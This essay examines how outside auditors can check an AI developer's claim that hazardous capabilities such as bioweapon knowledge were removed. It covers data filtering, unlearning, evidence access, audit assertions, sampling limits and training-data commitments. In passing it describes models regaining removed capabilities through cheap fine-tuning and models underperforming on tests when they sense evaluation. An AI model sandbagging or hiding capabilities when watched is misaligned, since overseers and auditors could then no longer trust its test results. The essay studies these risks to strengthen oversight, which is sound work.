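# What remains on trust when an AI developer controls the evidence that hazardous capabilities were removed

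## How hazardous capabilities are removed, and what an outside auditor is shown

A removal claim is an AI developer's statement that a model lacks a named hazardous capability because of something the developer did to the model's data, training or weights (the learned numbers that determine its output). The capability is often the ability to help with biological or chemical weapons. Decisions about releasing a model can rest on such claims. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that developers have sometimes cited data filtering to justify publishing a model's weights, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them.

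An auditor here is any outside party that checks a developer's claim that a hazardous capability was removed, whether a firm, a research group or a public body. Auditors rarely start from an independent record, because the developer collected the data, ran the training and kept the test results. The developer also usually selects what the auditor sees.

### Three ways to remove a capability

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, a long first phase in which it learns to predict the text of a very large collection of documents, called the corpus. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset. Developers use it to turn the pretrained model into a useful assistant, and anyone who has the weights can use it to teach the model something else.

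In filtering, the developer runs an automatic check over the corpus before pretraining, deletes the documents that look hazardous and trains the model on the rest. Most leading developers do some basic filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), and the argument for it is that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a pretrained model has it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists high cost, filtering errors and damage to the quality of the dataset as drawbacks, and adds that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrow behaviours.

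Unlearning starts from a model that has already learned the material. One common technique, gradient ascent, changes the weights to make a passage less probable, the reverse of ordinary training. Other techniques try to locate the knowledge in the network and disrupt it there. The effect tends to be shallow. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an unlearned model that regained most of its hazardous capabilities after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples, and cites the conclusion that current methods mostly obscure knowledge without removing it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) mixed gradient ascent into pretraining on an already filtered corpus, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their model with one billion weights needed over 20 times as much medical fine-tuning text as a model trained with filtering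 alone.

The third approach is to build a narrow model on limited data. Some biological models learn from protein sequences or genomes instead of general text, and their developers leave out the dangerous sequences. Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, and ESM3-open's excludes a large set of viral proteins. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested this approach by training protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins and about as well as the unfiltered ones on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance and cost 47 to 79 dollars in computing time for the largest model.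 A removal claim about an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) therefore covers only the weights as released, not what a user with 80 dollars and the right sequences can make of them.

The evidence available to an auditor depends on the removal method. With unlearning, an auditor who gets the model from before and after the process can compare the two directly. The data for a narrow model may come from a public database, as it did for Maiwald and colleagues. An auditor could then rebuild the filtered set from the same source, but would have only the developer's records as evidence that the model was trained on it. Auditors depend on the developer most with a general language model, because the evidence is spread across a private corpus.

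### An invented example

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A developer says that it removed virology text useful for weapons from a corpus of one billion documents, and that its new language model therefore cannot help anyone make a viral weapon. It gives an auditor a list that it says names every document used in pretraining, two checkpoints (copies of the model's weights saved at particular points in training), and a folder of results from its own tests. The auditor starts with nothing else. The corpus size is realistic, since *Deep Ignorance*, an open filtering experiment from EleutherAI, passed more than 400 million documents through a word blocklist and a classifier.

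### From raw corpus to published report

The evidence begins with the raw corpus, which a developer typically gathers from web crawls, licensed collections, its own users and the output of other models. Others may hold parts of it, since anyone can download a public web crawl, but only the developer has the record of what it combined. Little of that record becomes public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure questions. The average was about 41, and training data was among the most opaque topics. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the o3 and o4-mini models, gives OpenAI zero for disclosing the size of its data and zero for naming any third party with direct access to it. Companies have reasons to disclose little. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes training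 information as commercially sensitive and warns that some safety-relevant information could be useful to malicious actors. In the invented example, the developer extracted the document list from a record the auditor has never seen.

A full record of the filter would contain the classifier (a small model that scores each document for hazard), the cut-off score, every document's score and the deletions. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, gave a fairly detailed account of a filter built at Anthropic to remove text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of scoring documents, and a large model with written instructions did best on synthetic test documents. But adding it to their filter as a second stage on real pretraining data slightly increased the resulting model's hazardous knowledge,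 so an auditor who saw only the results on test documents would have endorsed the wrong filter.

Most accounts are much less detailed. In the GPT-5 system card, the document that accompanied that model's release, OpenAI mentions "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks" and adds a few general sentences. The filtering passage in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists kinds of content, such as personal data and sexual material, but gives no amounts. The developer also decides who sees the deleted text. There are safety as well as commercial reasons to keep it secret, because a file of everything a good filter removed would be a ready-made library for a weapon maker. The developer in the example hands over neither the filter nor the deleted text.

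An auditor could use training logs to check which files the model read and how much computing power the work took. The developer holds these logs, although a cloud company that rents out the machines may have its own usage records. A model may also be the product of more than one run. Beam's developers trained a second model from their pretrained checkpoint on separate safety data, then merged what two "teacher" models had learned into the final one. An auditor who checked only the pretraining corpus of such a model would miss whatever entered through the later data. Undisclosed runs are even harder to rule out. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) discuss compute accounting, the systematic tracking of computing power to show that no significant run is missing. They consider it technically difficult and expect auditors in less intensive audits to take a company's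 statements about compute on trust.

A long training run can produce many checkpoints, and the developer keeps them and chooses which to share. The most useful checkpoint for an auditor would come from a second model trained the same way on unfiltered data, but training one is expensive, and the developer may never have done it. Chen and colleagues trained such pairs because comparing the two models shows what the filter did.

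A developer similarly chooses how to report its internal tests. At the threshold Chen and colleagues selected, accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's margin above chance. "A third" and "2.9 percentage points" both describe that result accurately, but readers given only one figure would form a different impression of the filter depending on which they saw. Chen and colleagues published the baseline and plotted other thresholds as well, whereas the auditor in the invented example has a folder whose contents the developer chose.

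Anyone can test and fine-tune a released open-weight model without permission, but the developer of a closed model, which users reach only through the developer's service, decides which versions an outsider may test and for how long. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the access a biosecurity organisation received in one recent case. OpenAI opened access on 26 October, SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and the model went public four days later. SecureBio tested several variants of a single checkpoint, including one without biological safeguards. An early variant refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused all of them. The access was substantial and led to a repair, but SecureBio's four approaches (knowledge tests, agent tasks,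 refusal tests and manual probing by virologists) all examined the model's behaviour, and none examined the corpus or the filter.

The last record is the published report, and the developer may control part of that too. When the evaluation nonprofit METR reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report, it worked solely from the company's text, and Anthropic could veto publication (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic made no redactions. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its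 findings depended on them. The public may thus have to rely on an auditor's reading of evidence that the auditor cannot publish.

### Residual trust

Residual trust is the part of a conclusion that still depends on the developer's honesty and care after the auditor has done every available check. In the example, the auditor can draw documents from the document list, read them and find no virology. This supports a conclusion about the list, but a conclusion about the model also requires that the list cover everything the model learned from. That coverage is one of several separately checkable assertions in the removal claim, and the auditor cannot establish it by reading documents from the list, however many they read. The same gap would exist if the developer were scrupulously honest, so describing what remains on trust does not accuse the developer of anything.

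How much an auditor must take on trust depends on access and time. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels. In a first-level audit, which typically takes a few weeks, auditors take the company's representations largely at face value. In a second-level audit, which takes months, auditors rely mainly on direct evidence, but they still assume that the areas they sampled are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. They could not detect an undisclosed training run. At the third level, the remaining doubt is mostly about sophisticated deception. The fourth is meant to detect even that, with tools such as hardware that certifies what it has computed. An auditor with a list, two checkpoints and a folder is near the bottom of this scale. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

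In the definition, "care" matters as much as "honesty". *Anthropic Risk Report*, a news article (Constantin, 2026), describes a failure that Anthropic itself disclosed. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's bioweapon classifiers, which block dangerous exchanges while a model is in use, did not run on traffic through its human-feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had that access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. A flag meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so the gap left no trace outside the raw transcripts. The case involved a safeguard around a model and no claim that capabilities had been removed, but a similar error is easy to imagine in a data pipeline. If a filter skipped a batch of files without any warning, the developer could honestly give an auditor a false assurance.

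### Doubts that an honest developer cannot settle

Some doubts about a removal claim do not depend on trust in the developer, such as whether a test was too weak to find a capability that is still there. Evo 2's developers kept dangerous viral data out of its training, but Scale AI reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's hidden layers, the stages of computation between input and output, and that common techniques can recover it. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, also presents this research, which needed no confidential records because Evo 2's weights are public. The remedy for a weak test is better elicitation, meaning prompting, tool use or further training that aims to bring out the most a model can do. An auditor with the weights and enough skill can do this alone.

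A model may also do worse on a test than it could, for instance because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August document behind Constantin's article, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Among the limitations of that argument, it lists the possibility that such capabilities are stronger, and the models' awareness of being evaluated more common, than the company believes. If so, the developer could share every result in good faith and both it and the auditor would still be misled.

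Finally, the auditor may be incompetent or have a conflict of interest. SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too close to the company to check it, and writes that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules for accountants. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. This is one critic's opinion, and the ties do not show that any METR finding was wrong, but they are a reason to want a different or second auditor. A firm that satisfied every rule for accountants would meet Gyges's objection about independence, but in the invented example it would still receive the same list, two checkpoints and folder.

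## The separate assertions inside a removal claim

The developer in the invented example claims that it removed the dangerous virology text, so its model cannot help anyone make a viral weapon. No single check could confirm this. The filter may have worked well but been run on only part of the corpus, or the model may have picked up the missing knowledge at a later stage. Financial auditors have the same difficulty with the claim that "the accounts are right", so they divide it into assertions, statements that can each be true or false independently and need their own evidence.

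### How auditors divide a set of accounts

The usual list comes from International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 315. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, explains the list to its exam candidates with a sample test for each assertion. Occurrence means that the recorded transactions happened, so that a sale in the books was a sale to a real customer. Existence means that the assets and debts recorded at the end of the period are real. Completeness means that the accounts include everything they should. Accuracy means that the amounts are correct. Cut-off means that transactions are recorded in the correct period, so that goods that left the warehouse in January do not count towards December's sales. Classification means that each transaction is in the proper account, so that a purchase of raw materials does not appear under repairs.

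Auditors assess these assertions separately because good evidence for one may be useless for another. AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 500 Audit Evidence* (2015), the Australian version of the international standard on evidence, uses the example of inventory. An auditor who has seen the goods in the warehouse knows that they exist, but still has to find out what they are worth.

The American standard, PCAOB's *AS 1105*, groups the assertions into five categories but permits an auditor to use different assertions if they are sufficient to identify what could be materially wrong. The rules on evidence may soon change. In August, the international standard-setter, IAASB (2026), opened a consultation on revisions to three standards, including the one on audit evidence.

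### Testing in two directions

To check occurrence, an auditor picks entries from the sales ledger and traces each one back to an invoice, a dispatch note and a customer's order. This can reveal an invented sale, which has no customer's order, but not a real sale that nobody entered, because the auditor picks only from the ledger. To find omissions, the auditor has to start with the customers' orders and trace them forward to the ledger.

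Existence and completeness are easy to confuse, and ACCA sets a practice question on the difference. An auditor picks a sample of machines from a company's asset register and goes to look at them. This is evidence only that the listed machines exist. To test completeness, the auditor would pick machines on the factory floor and look for them in the register.

Which direction matters more depends on which error would suit the company. A company that wants to look healthy may overstate its sales and understate its debts. AUASB notes that examining the recorded debts doesn't provide relevant evidence of whether debts are understated, but later payments, unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements and records of goods that arrived without a matching invoice may.

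A developer looks better if its records understate the hazardous text in a corpus, just as a company looks better if its accounts understate its debts. An auditor who reads documents drawn from the developer's list can find hazardous ones only if they are on that list. To find a document missing from the list, the auditor needs another source, such as a log of the files that the training machines read, the bills for licensed data, or tests of the model's knowledge.

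An auditor also needs to check test results in two directions. Tracing the results in the developer's folder back to the test runs will expose invented results. To find results that the developer left out, the auditor has to start with a record of all the runs and compare it with the folder.

### What the developer asserts

The removal claim in the example contains at least seven assertions. Some match the accountants' categories closely and others only loosely.

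The developer asserts that the filter ran as described. This resembles the occurrence assertion, and an auditor can test it only if the description is exact. EleutherAI described its *Deep Ignorance* filter in unusual detail, but according to one sentence the filter looks for documents with two or more words from the blocklist, while the next sentence implies more than two. EleutherAI published the code, so anyone can look up the rule. By contrast, the *Beam Model Technical Report* mentions automated filtering but leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future work, so an auditor would find nothing definite enough to test.

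The developer also asserts that the corpus it showed is complete. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that proving a dataset contains nothing harmful guarantees nothing about the model, because the developer may have trained it on a different dataset.

A removal claim also asserts that later training brought nothing back. After training on the main corpus, many developers add a shorter stage with selected documents, which EleutherAI calls annealing. These documents can be richer in science than the main corpus. EleutherAI's blocklist caught 8.42% of the documents in the main corpus and 9.36% of the annealing documents. A developer that filtered only the main corpus would have let that 9.36% through.

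Later stages may also use synthetic data, which is text written by another model. If that model learned from an unfiltered corpus, its output could contain the facts that the filter removed. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a related effect on behaviour. A model with a harmful disposition produced training examples for a second model, and removing the harmful actions from the examples did not reduce how often the second model misbehaved. Filtering is more likely to work on knowledge of virology than on a disposition, because a model probably can't learn a laboratory procedure unless it appears in the text in some form. Still, the result is a reason to ask which model wrote the synthetic data as well as what the data contains.

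The stated error rates are another assertion, similar to accuracy in the accounts. A filter has two, precision, which is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous, and recall, which is the share of hazardous documents that the filter flags. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports 44% precision at 98% recall for EleutherAI's biology classifier, so more than half of what it flags is harmless and 2% of the hazardous documents get through. If a million of the billion documents in the invented corpus were hazardous, a filter with 98% recall would leave 20,000 in place. *Beyond Data Filtering* also attributes the removal of over 8% of the training data to this classifier, whereas EleutherAI's own account attributes the 8.42% to the blocklist alone. Readers can catch such a mistake only when the original figures are public.

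Even a correct error rate depends on what counts as an error. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that unwanted text often sits inside otherwise harmless documents. Two careful people could label the same long document differently because of one paragraph.

The remaining assertions concern tests. One is that the developer released the same checkpoint it tested. This is a little like cut-off, because a test result belongs to one version of a model just as a sale belongs to one accounting period. Another is that the folder contains every relevant test, which is again an assertion of completeness.

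The last assertion is that elicitation was strong enough to bring out what the model can do. This is a matter of judgement, and developers have got it wrong. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes cybersecurity tests at Meta that other researchers repeated with better elicitation. The score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. The model turned out not to have dangerous abilities, but Meta's tests had not been good enough to show that.

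The training data is worth checking even if strong tests of the released model find no hazardous capability. A removal claim includes a reason the capability is missing, and that reason affects how long the capability will stay missing. EleutherAI's filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biology text related to the hazard, over ten times more than models with safeguards added after pretraining. If a developer used unlearning and called it filtering, its model could pass an ordinary test, but users would find the capability much easier to restore than they had been told.

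### Anthropic's 2025 filtering experiment

The report by Chen and colleagues on data filtering at Anthropic is useful for trying out this division. They trained and compared models for an experiment, and did not claim that any released Claude model lacks a capability because of the filter. It is therefore not a flaw that their report lacks the evidence a removal claim would need.

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they generated some. For harmless documents, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a public test of general knowledge. For harmful ones, they had a version of the same model that does not refuse requests answer questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet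 with written instructions scored 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run over a whole corpus, so they used the small one for the filtering.

The filtered and unfiltered models in each pair were trained on the same number of documents, with the filtered set drawn from a larger initial pool. Otherwise, the filtered model might have done worse simply because it was trained on less text. In the headline result, filtering with a cut-off score of 0.939 reduced the model's margin above chance on WMDP by a third, with no significant drop on the tests of harmless knowledge.

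An outsider can recalculate that reduction from the two published accuracy figures, each with a stated uncertainty of 0.4 points. If the errors ran in opposite directions, the true reduction could be as low as 25% or as high as 41%. An outsider can also read the test questions and could apply the same design to another corpus.

Outsiders cannot check the experiment itself, because Anthropic did not publish the corpus, the classifier or the trained models. The report describes the models only as medium-sized and does not give the share of documents that the filter removed. Readers therefore have to take Anthropic's word for the two accuracy figures. There is no particular reason to doubt them, and the report includes an unwelcome result, that the second-stage filter made matters slightly worse. For an experiment from the same month, EleutherAI released its data, its filtering code and models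 of 6.9 billion parameters trained with and without the filter, so anyone with suitable hardware can test both on the same questions.

Chen and colleagues read samples of the documents that their classifier had flagged and found that these matched what they meant to remove. This checks for harmless text that the filter deleted by mistake. A removal claim depends more on the opposite error, hazardous text that the filter kept, and finding it requires reading documents that the filter passed. The report does not describe anyone doing this. The F1 scores do reflect missed documents, but only among the synthetic ones, which had already proved a poor guide to real pretraining data.

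The experiment also used WMDP both as the source of the harmful test documents and as the measure of the final result, so the filter may suit that test's topics better than it suits the hazard in general. WMDP scores can also reflect more than knowledge. EleutherAI found that choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. Chen and colleagues did not determine how much of the lost capability fine-tuning would restore, so a developer that based a removal claim on this experiment would have to supply that evidence.

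### Four classes of assertion

An auditor can retest an assertion if they can repeat the developer's work and compare the results. They can sample it if they can check some of the items and draw a conclusion about the rest. They can corroborate it if a source that the developer does not control supports it. If none of these is possible, the auditor must rely on the developer's word.

The class depends on access, so the table gives two answers for each assertion. Under "full inspection", the auditor works on the developer's premises with the listed documents, the unfiltered text, the filter and its scores, the later datasets the developer discloses, the test results, and checkpoints the auditor may fine-tune. The final column applies to the auditor in the invented example, who has the document list, two checkpoints and a folder of results.

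| Assertion | Class under full inspection | Reason | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter ran as described | Can be retested | The auditor can run the filter again on the raw text and compare the deletions | Developer's word, since the auditor has neither filter nor raw text |
| The corpus shown is the whole corpus | Rests on the developer's word | No check that starts from the list can find a document missing from it | Developer's word |
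| Later stages brought nothing back | Can be sampled | The auditor can read part of the later data that the developer discloses | Developer's word, since the list covers only pretraining |
| The filter's error rates are as stated | Can be sampled | Experts can label a random selection of kept and deleted documents | Can be sampled in part, from the kept documents |
| The checkpoint tested is the one released | Can be corroborated | A cloud company that hosts the released model could confirm that the files match | Developer's word until a host confirms it |
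| Every relevant test was reported | Rests on the developer's word | The folder holds no trace of a test that the developer left out | Developer's word |
| Elicitation was strong enough | Can be retested | The auditor can repeat the tests with better prompts, tools and fine-tuning | Can be retested on the two checkpoints |

Retesting the filter takes relatively little computing power. EleutherAI's whole filtering run used less than 1% as much as training did, and took about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips. A successful rerun shows that the filter produces the stated deletions from the stated text, but not that the developer trained the model on the result. An auditor can refute the developer's assertion about elicitation by getting more out of the model than the developer did, but trying hard and failing only makes the assertion more likely to be true.

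Sampling is only as reliable as the list the samples are drawn from, and for the later stages the developer supplies that list too. The corroboration in the table requires an outside host that the auditor can ask, and there is none if the developer runs the model on its own machines. If the weights are public, the auditor can compare the released file with the tested one directly.

Even with full inspection, an auditor would have to take the developer's word for two assertions, both about completeness. More work of the same kind would not change that. According to the PCAOB, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for its poor quality, and questioning a company's staff does not by itself provide enough evidence for a relevant assertion. By this standard, an auditor with full inspection would still lack the evidence to endorse the whole removal claim.

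### When access changes

Outsiders must take the developer's word that the corpus is complete, partly because of how developers keep and share records. A different arrangement can move this assertion to another class. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer give an auditor a training transcript containing the data in the order it was used, the code, and checkpoints saved at regular intervals. The auditor then applies two tests.

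One test relies on short-lived memorisation, in which a language model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it. The auditor can take some of the declared documents and look for this effect in the checkpoint that follows them. The test detects declared data that the developer never used, but not undeclared data, because the auditor does not know which passages to try.

In the other test, the auditor repeats a stretch of training between two neighbouring checkpoints, using only the declared data. If the resulting weights clearly differ from the developer's, the original training used something undeclared. Repeating training takes a lot of computation, so the auditor can check only a few stretches. Choi and colleagues tried both tests on a small model of 124 million parameters and concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches would go undetected. A few thousand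 virology papers in a billion documents would be a modest amount. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from rewards for its own output. The auditor in the invented example could hardly use this test, because two checkpoints leave only one stretch to repeat, and that may be most of the training run.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) move part of the work to the developer. During training, a sealed program records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and a code computed from the data used. Each record is linked to the previous one, so altering one later breaks the chain. The program also replays a random selection of updates to check whether the declared data produces the recorded change. Replaying 1% of updates caught almost all tampering on the scale that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a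 model. Training took up to 19% longer.

How much of such a certificate an auditor can check depends on their access. An auditor with the training data and the weights can check that particular documents were in the training run and that others were not. An auditor with only the weights can still check that a given text was absent. An auditor who can use the model only through the developer's online service can do neither check and must take the developer's word.

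The developer must create the certificate during training, so it cannot cover a model that already exists. The lookup finds only exact text and would probably miss a paraphrase of a dangerous paper. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge or modify the sealed program, although it runs on the developer's own machines. They tested models of up to 2 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. For a large closed model today, outsiders still have to take the developer's word that the corpus is complete.

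Access also affects the elicitation assertion. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators can often only send questions and read answers. They can improve the prompts but cannot fine-tune the model, so they can retest only part of what the assertion covers. An assertion can also drop to a lower class over time. Charnock and colleagues stress that evaluators need lasting access to the same model, because they cannot repeat a test on a version the developer has withdrawn.

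### When an honest developer has lost its records

Suppose the developer in the example filtered its corpus carefully, then deleted the raw text and the classifier's scores to save storage, and now invites an auditor to inspect everything it has. The auditor cannot run the filter on the deleted text, so the assertion that the filter ran as described can no longer be retested and rests on the developer's word. The auditor also cannot establish the filter's recall, because that requires both the hazardous documents it caught and those it missed.

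The auditor can still run some checks. If the developer kept the classifier, the auditor can run it over the documents on the list and confirm that none scores above the cut-off. If the corpus drew on public web crawls, the auditor can download those again and rebuild part of the raw text. ISCA's *SSA 315 (Revised August 2021)* (2021), the Singapore version of ISA 315, recognises that an auditor sometimes has to test a company's controls because other evidence would not be sufficient. For a data pipeline, such a control might be a count at each step to confirm that the documents kept and deleted add up to the documents received, but this too works only if the developer saved the counts.

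The developer's honesty does not restore the lost class. ISCA gives two examples of companies that an auditor may be unable to audit properly. In one, the auditor doubts the managers' integrity. In the other, the company has handled changes to its computer systems badly, and the auditor cannot rely on its records. In either case the auditor may have to qualify the opinion, decline to give one or withdraw. The honest developer could sincerely sign a written representation that the filter ran, but the signers would be relying on memory.

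AUASB notes that some electronic information cannot be retrieved after a certain time, so a financial auditor may need to ask the company to retain it or do the work while it is still available. For a removal claim, the auditor has to make the request before training starts. It should cover the raw text, the classifier and its scores, the counts at each step, and enough checkpoints that an auditor can feasibly repeat the training between two of them.

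## What a sample proves when the developer supplies the list

The auditor in the invented example can start one check immediately by reading a sample of documents from the developer's list of one billion. Finding no virology useful for a weapon would suggest that the corpus holds little or none. How strongly it suggests this depends on the size of the sample, how well the auditor recognises hazardous text, and whether the list is complete.

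### How large a sample has to be

Let p be the share of listed documents that are hazardous, and n the number of documents the auditor draws at random. Each draw misses with probability 1 − p, so the chance of finding at least one hazardous document is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. The auditor therefore needs to draw about 3/p documents for a 95% chance of finding a hazardous one.

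Suppose the filter missed 10,000 hazardous documents. Then p is one in 100,000, and the auditor needs a sample of about 300,000. A sample of 10,000 would contain no hazardous documents about nine times out of ten.

By the same formula, an auditor who draws n documents and finds nothing hazardous can say with 95% confidence that the hazardous share is below about 3/n. If the share were higher, an auditor drawing that many would find a hazardous document at least 95% of the time.

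| Documents sampled | Chance of finding at least one, if 10,000 are hazardous | Hazardous documents that a clean sample still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 30,000 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | almost 100% | 1,000 |

No practical random sample can rule out the presence of a few critical documents. If the corpus contains one copy of a complete laboratory protocol, a random sample of 300,000 documents has a 0.03% chance of including it.

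### When the grader makes mistakes

At two minutes a document, one person would need 10,000 hours, or more than five working years, to read 300,000 documents, so the auditor will probably have a model grade them first. If that model wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless documents, it will produce about 300 false flags and only three true ones. An auditor who treated every flag as correct would estimate that the corpus contains about a million hazardous documents, roughly a hundred times the true number. Subtracting the expected 300 false flags does not fix the estimate, because their number typically varies by about 17 in either direction, which is more than the three true flags. Experts have to read the flagged documents, which takes about ten hours at the same pace.

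Missed documents are a bigger problem, because nobody rereads what the grader passed. If the grader recognises 80% of hazardous documents, the auditor needs a sample of 375,000 documents instead of 300,000. Even this correction assumes that the grader and the filter make unrelated mistakes. If the auditor borrows the developer's own classifier, the sample will look clean whatever the corpus contains, since every listed document has already passed that classifier. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, similarly points out that a training set with "0%" unsafe images has none only according to the labelling model used to build it.

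The auditor therefore needs a grader built differently. To measure how much the grader misses, the auditor can slip known hazardous documents into the sample and count how many the grader flags. These should be real documents, since Chen and colleagues found that scores on synthetic ones were a poor guide to performance on real pretraining data.

### A sample covers only the list

An auditor draws a sample from a list called the sampling frame, and all the figures above apply only to documents on that list. Suppose the developer left off ten million documents, perhaps a folder of licensed journals. Even if the auditor read every listed document and found nothing hazardous, that would reveal nothing about the missing ones. The omission would not show up in the formula either, because p and n both refer to listed documents.

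Financial auditors often sample from lists that the audited company produced, and their standards address the risk that such a list is incomplete. XRB's *ISA (NZ) 530* (2011), the New Zealand version of the international standard on sampling, defines the population as the data that the auditor samples from and wants to draw conclusions about. These are the same only if the list is complete, so the standard requires the auditor to obtain evidence that it is. FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 500* (2013), a British version of the standard on evidence, gives the example of an auditor who tests whether a company's payments were authorised. The results are less reliable if the list of payments is incomplete, and an unauthorised payment is the kind that somebody might leave off.

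The American rule is similar. An auditor who uses information produced by the company must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the company's controls over them. The PCAOB has a further rule for electronic information that the company received from outside and passes on to the auditor. The auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company handled it, then test either whether the company changed it or whether the controls over its handling work. In a training corpus, this rule would apply to the developer's copy of a public web crawl, which the auditor could compare with the original, but it would not help with a folder that has no outside original.

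Without such evidence, the auditor in the example can make a claim only about the listed documents. A clean sample of 300,000 justifies the conclusion, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 10,000 of the listed documents are hazardous, but it does not justify the same conclusion about the training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) suggests that significant omissions might show in a model's behaviour, but a few thousand missing papers might have no noticeable effect.

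### Choosing what to sample

The auditor, not the developer, has to draw the sample. Under both the British and the American standard, auditors who test hand-picked items cannot project the results to the items they didn't test. If the developer picked 300,000 documents, the auditor would have evidence only about those documents.

Some documents may be unavailable because a file is corrupt or a licence forbids sharing it. Under the XRB standard, a selected item counts as an error if the auditor cannot test it in any suitable way. One missing document in a sample of 300,000 would raise the upper limit from 10,000 hazardous documents to about 16,000. Without this rule, a developer could withhold hazardous documents by claiming they were lost. The auditor may treat an error as a one-off only in extremely rare circumstances, and needs a high degree of certainty that it does not represent the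 rest. If several errors share a feature, such as a language or source, the auditor may decide to check every item with that feature.

To estimate the filter's recall, the auditor has to sample both the documents the filter kept, to find misses, and the documents it removed, to find harmless text deleted by mistake. Suppose the filter removed two million documents and a sample shows that half were hazardous, so it caught about a million. If it missed 10,000, its recall was 99%. But an auditor who read only 10,000 kept documents and found nothing hazardous could not rule out 300,000 misses, which would mean a recall of 77%.

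An auditor with access to the filter's scores can look where misses are most likely. Suppose ten million kept documents scored just below the cut-off, and 9,000 of the 10,000 misses are among them. A sample of about 3,300 from that group would have a 95% chance of including a miss. A sample this small can show that the filter missed something, but finding no misses in it is weak evidence that the filter missed nothing, because XRB's standard lets an auditor project results from one part of a population only to that part. The other 990 million documents would still contain 1,000 misses, and a 95% chance of finding one of those would require a sample of about three million.

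The filter's design may also divide the corpus into useful groups. In one of its pipelines, EleutherAI ran the documents for the final training stage through a word blocklist, then used a classifier to review only those the blocklist flagged. About 90.6% of the documents entered the training set without classifier review, the classifier approved another 4.4%, and it rejected just under 5%. A hazardous paper that avoids the listed words, perhaps because it is in another language, would be in the first group. It would have no classifier score, so the auditor could find it only by sampling that group at random or running a different classifier over it.

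Long documents may deserve extra attention, since a textbook can teach more than a forum post. Financial auditors sometimes sample individual dollars instead of accounts, which makes large balances more likely to be chosen. Similarly, an auditor could pick words at random from the corpus and read the document each one came from.

### Fixing the list in advance

A developer that learns which documents the auditor has picked could replace the awkward ones before handing them over. A cryptographic commitment prevents this. Before the auditor chooses the sample, the developer gives the auditor a hash of the list. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the list's contents.

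A developer with a large corpus usually commits to its list of documents with a Merkle tree, which *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains for training data. The developer hashes each document, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains. To prove later that a document was on the list, the developer supplies the document's hash and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree, or about 30 hashes for a billion documents. The auditor recomputes the path and checks that it ends at the same root.

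In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training, the model's owner publishes the roots of the starting model and the dataset before training begins. A developer that did the same could not edit the list after seeing how the model turned out.

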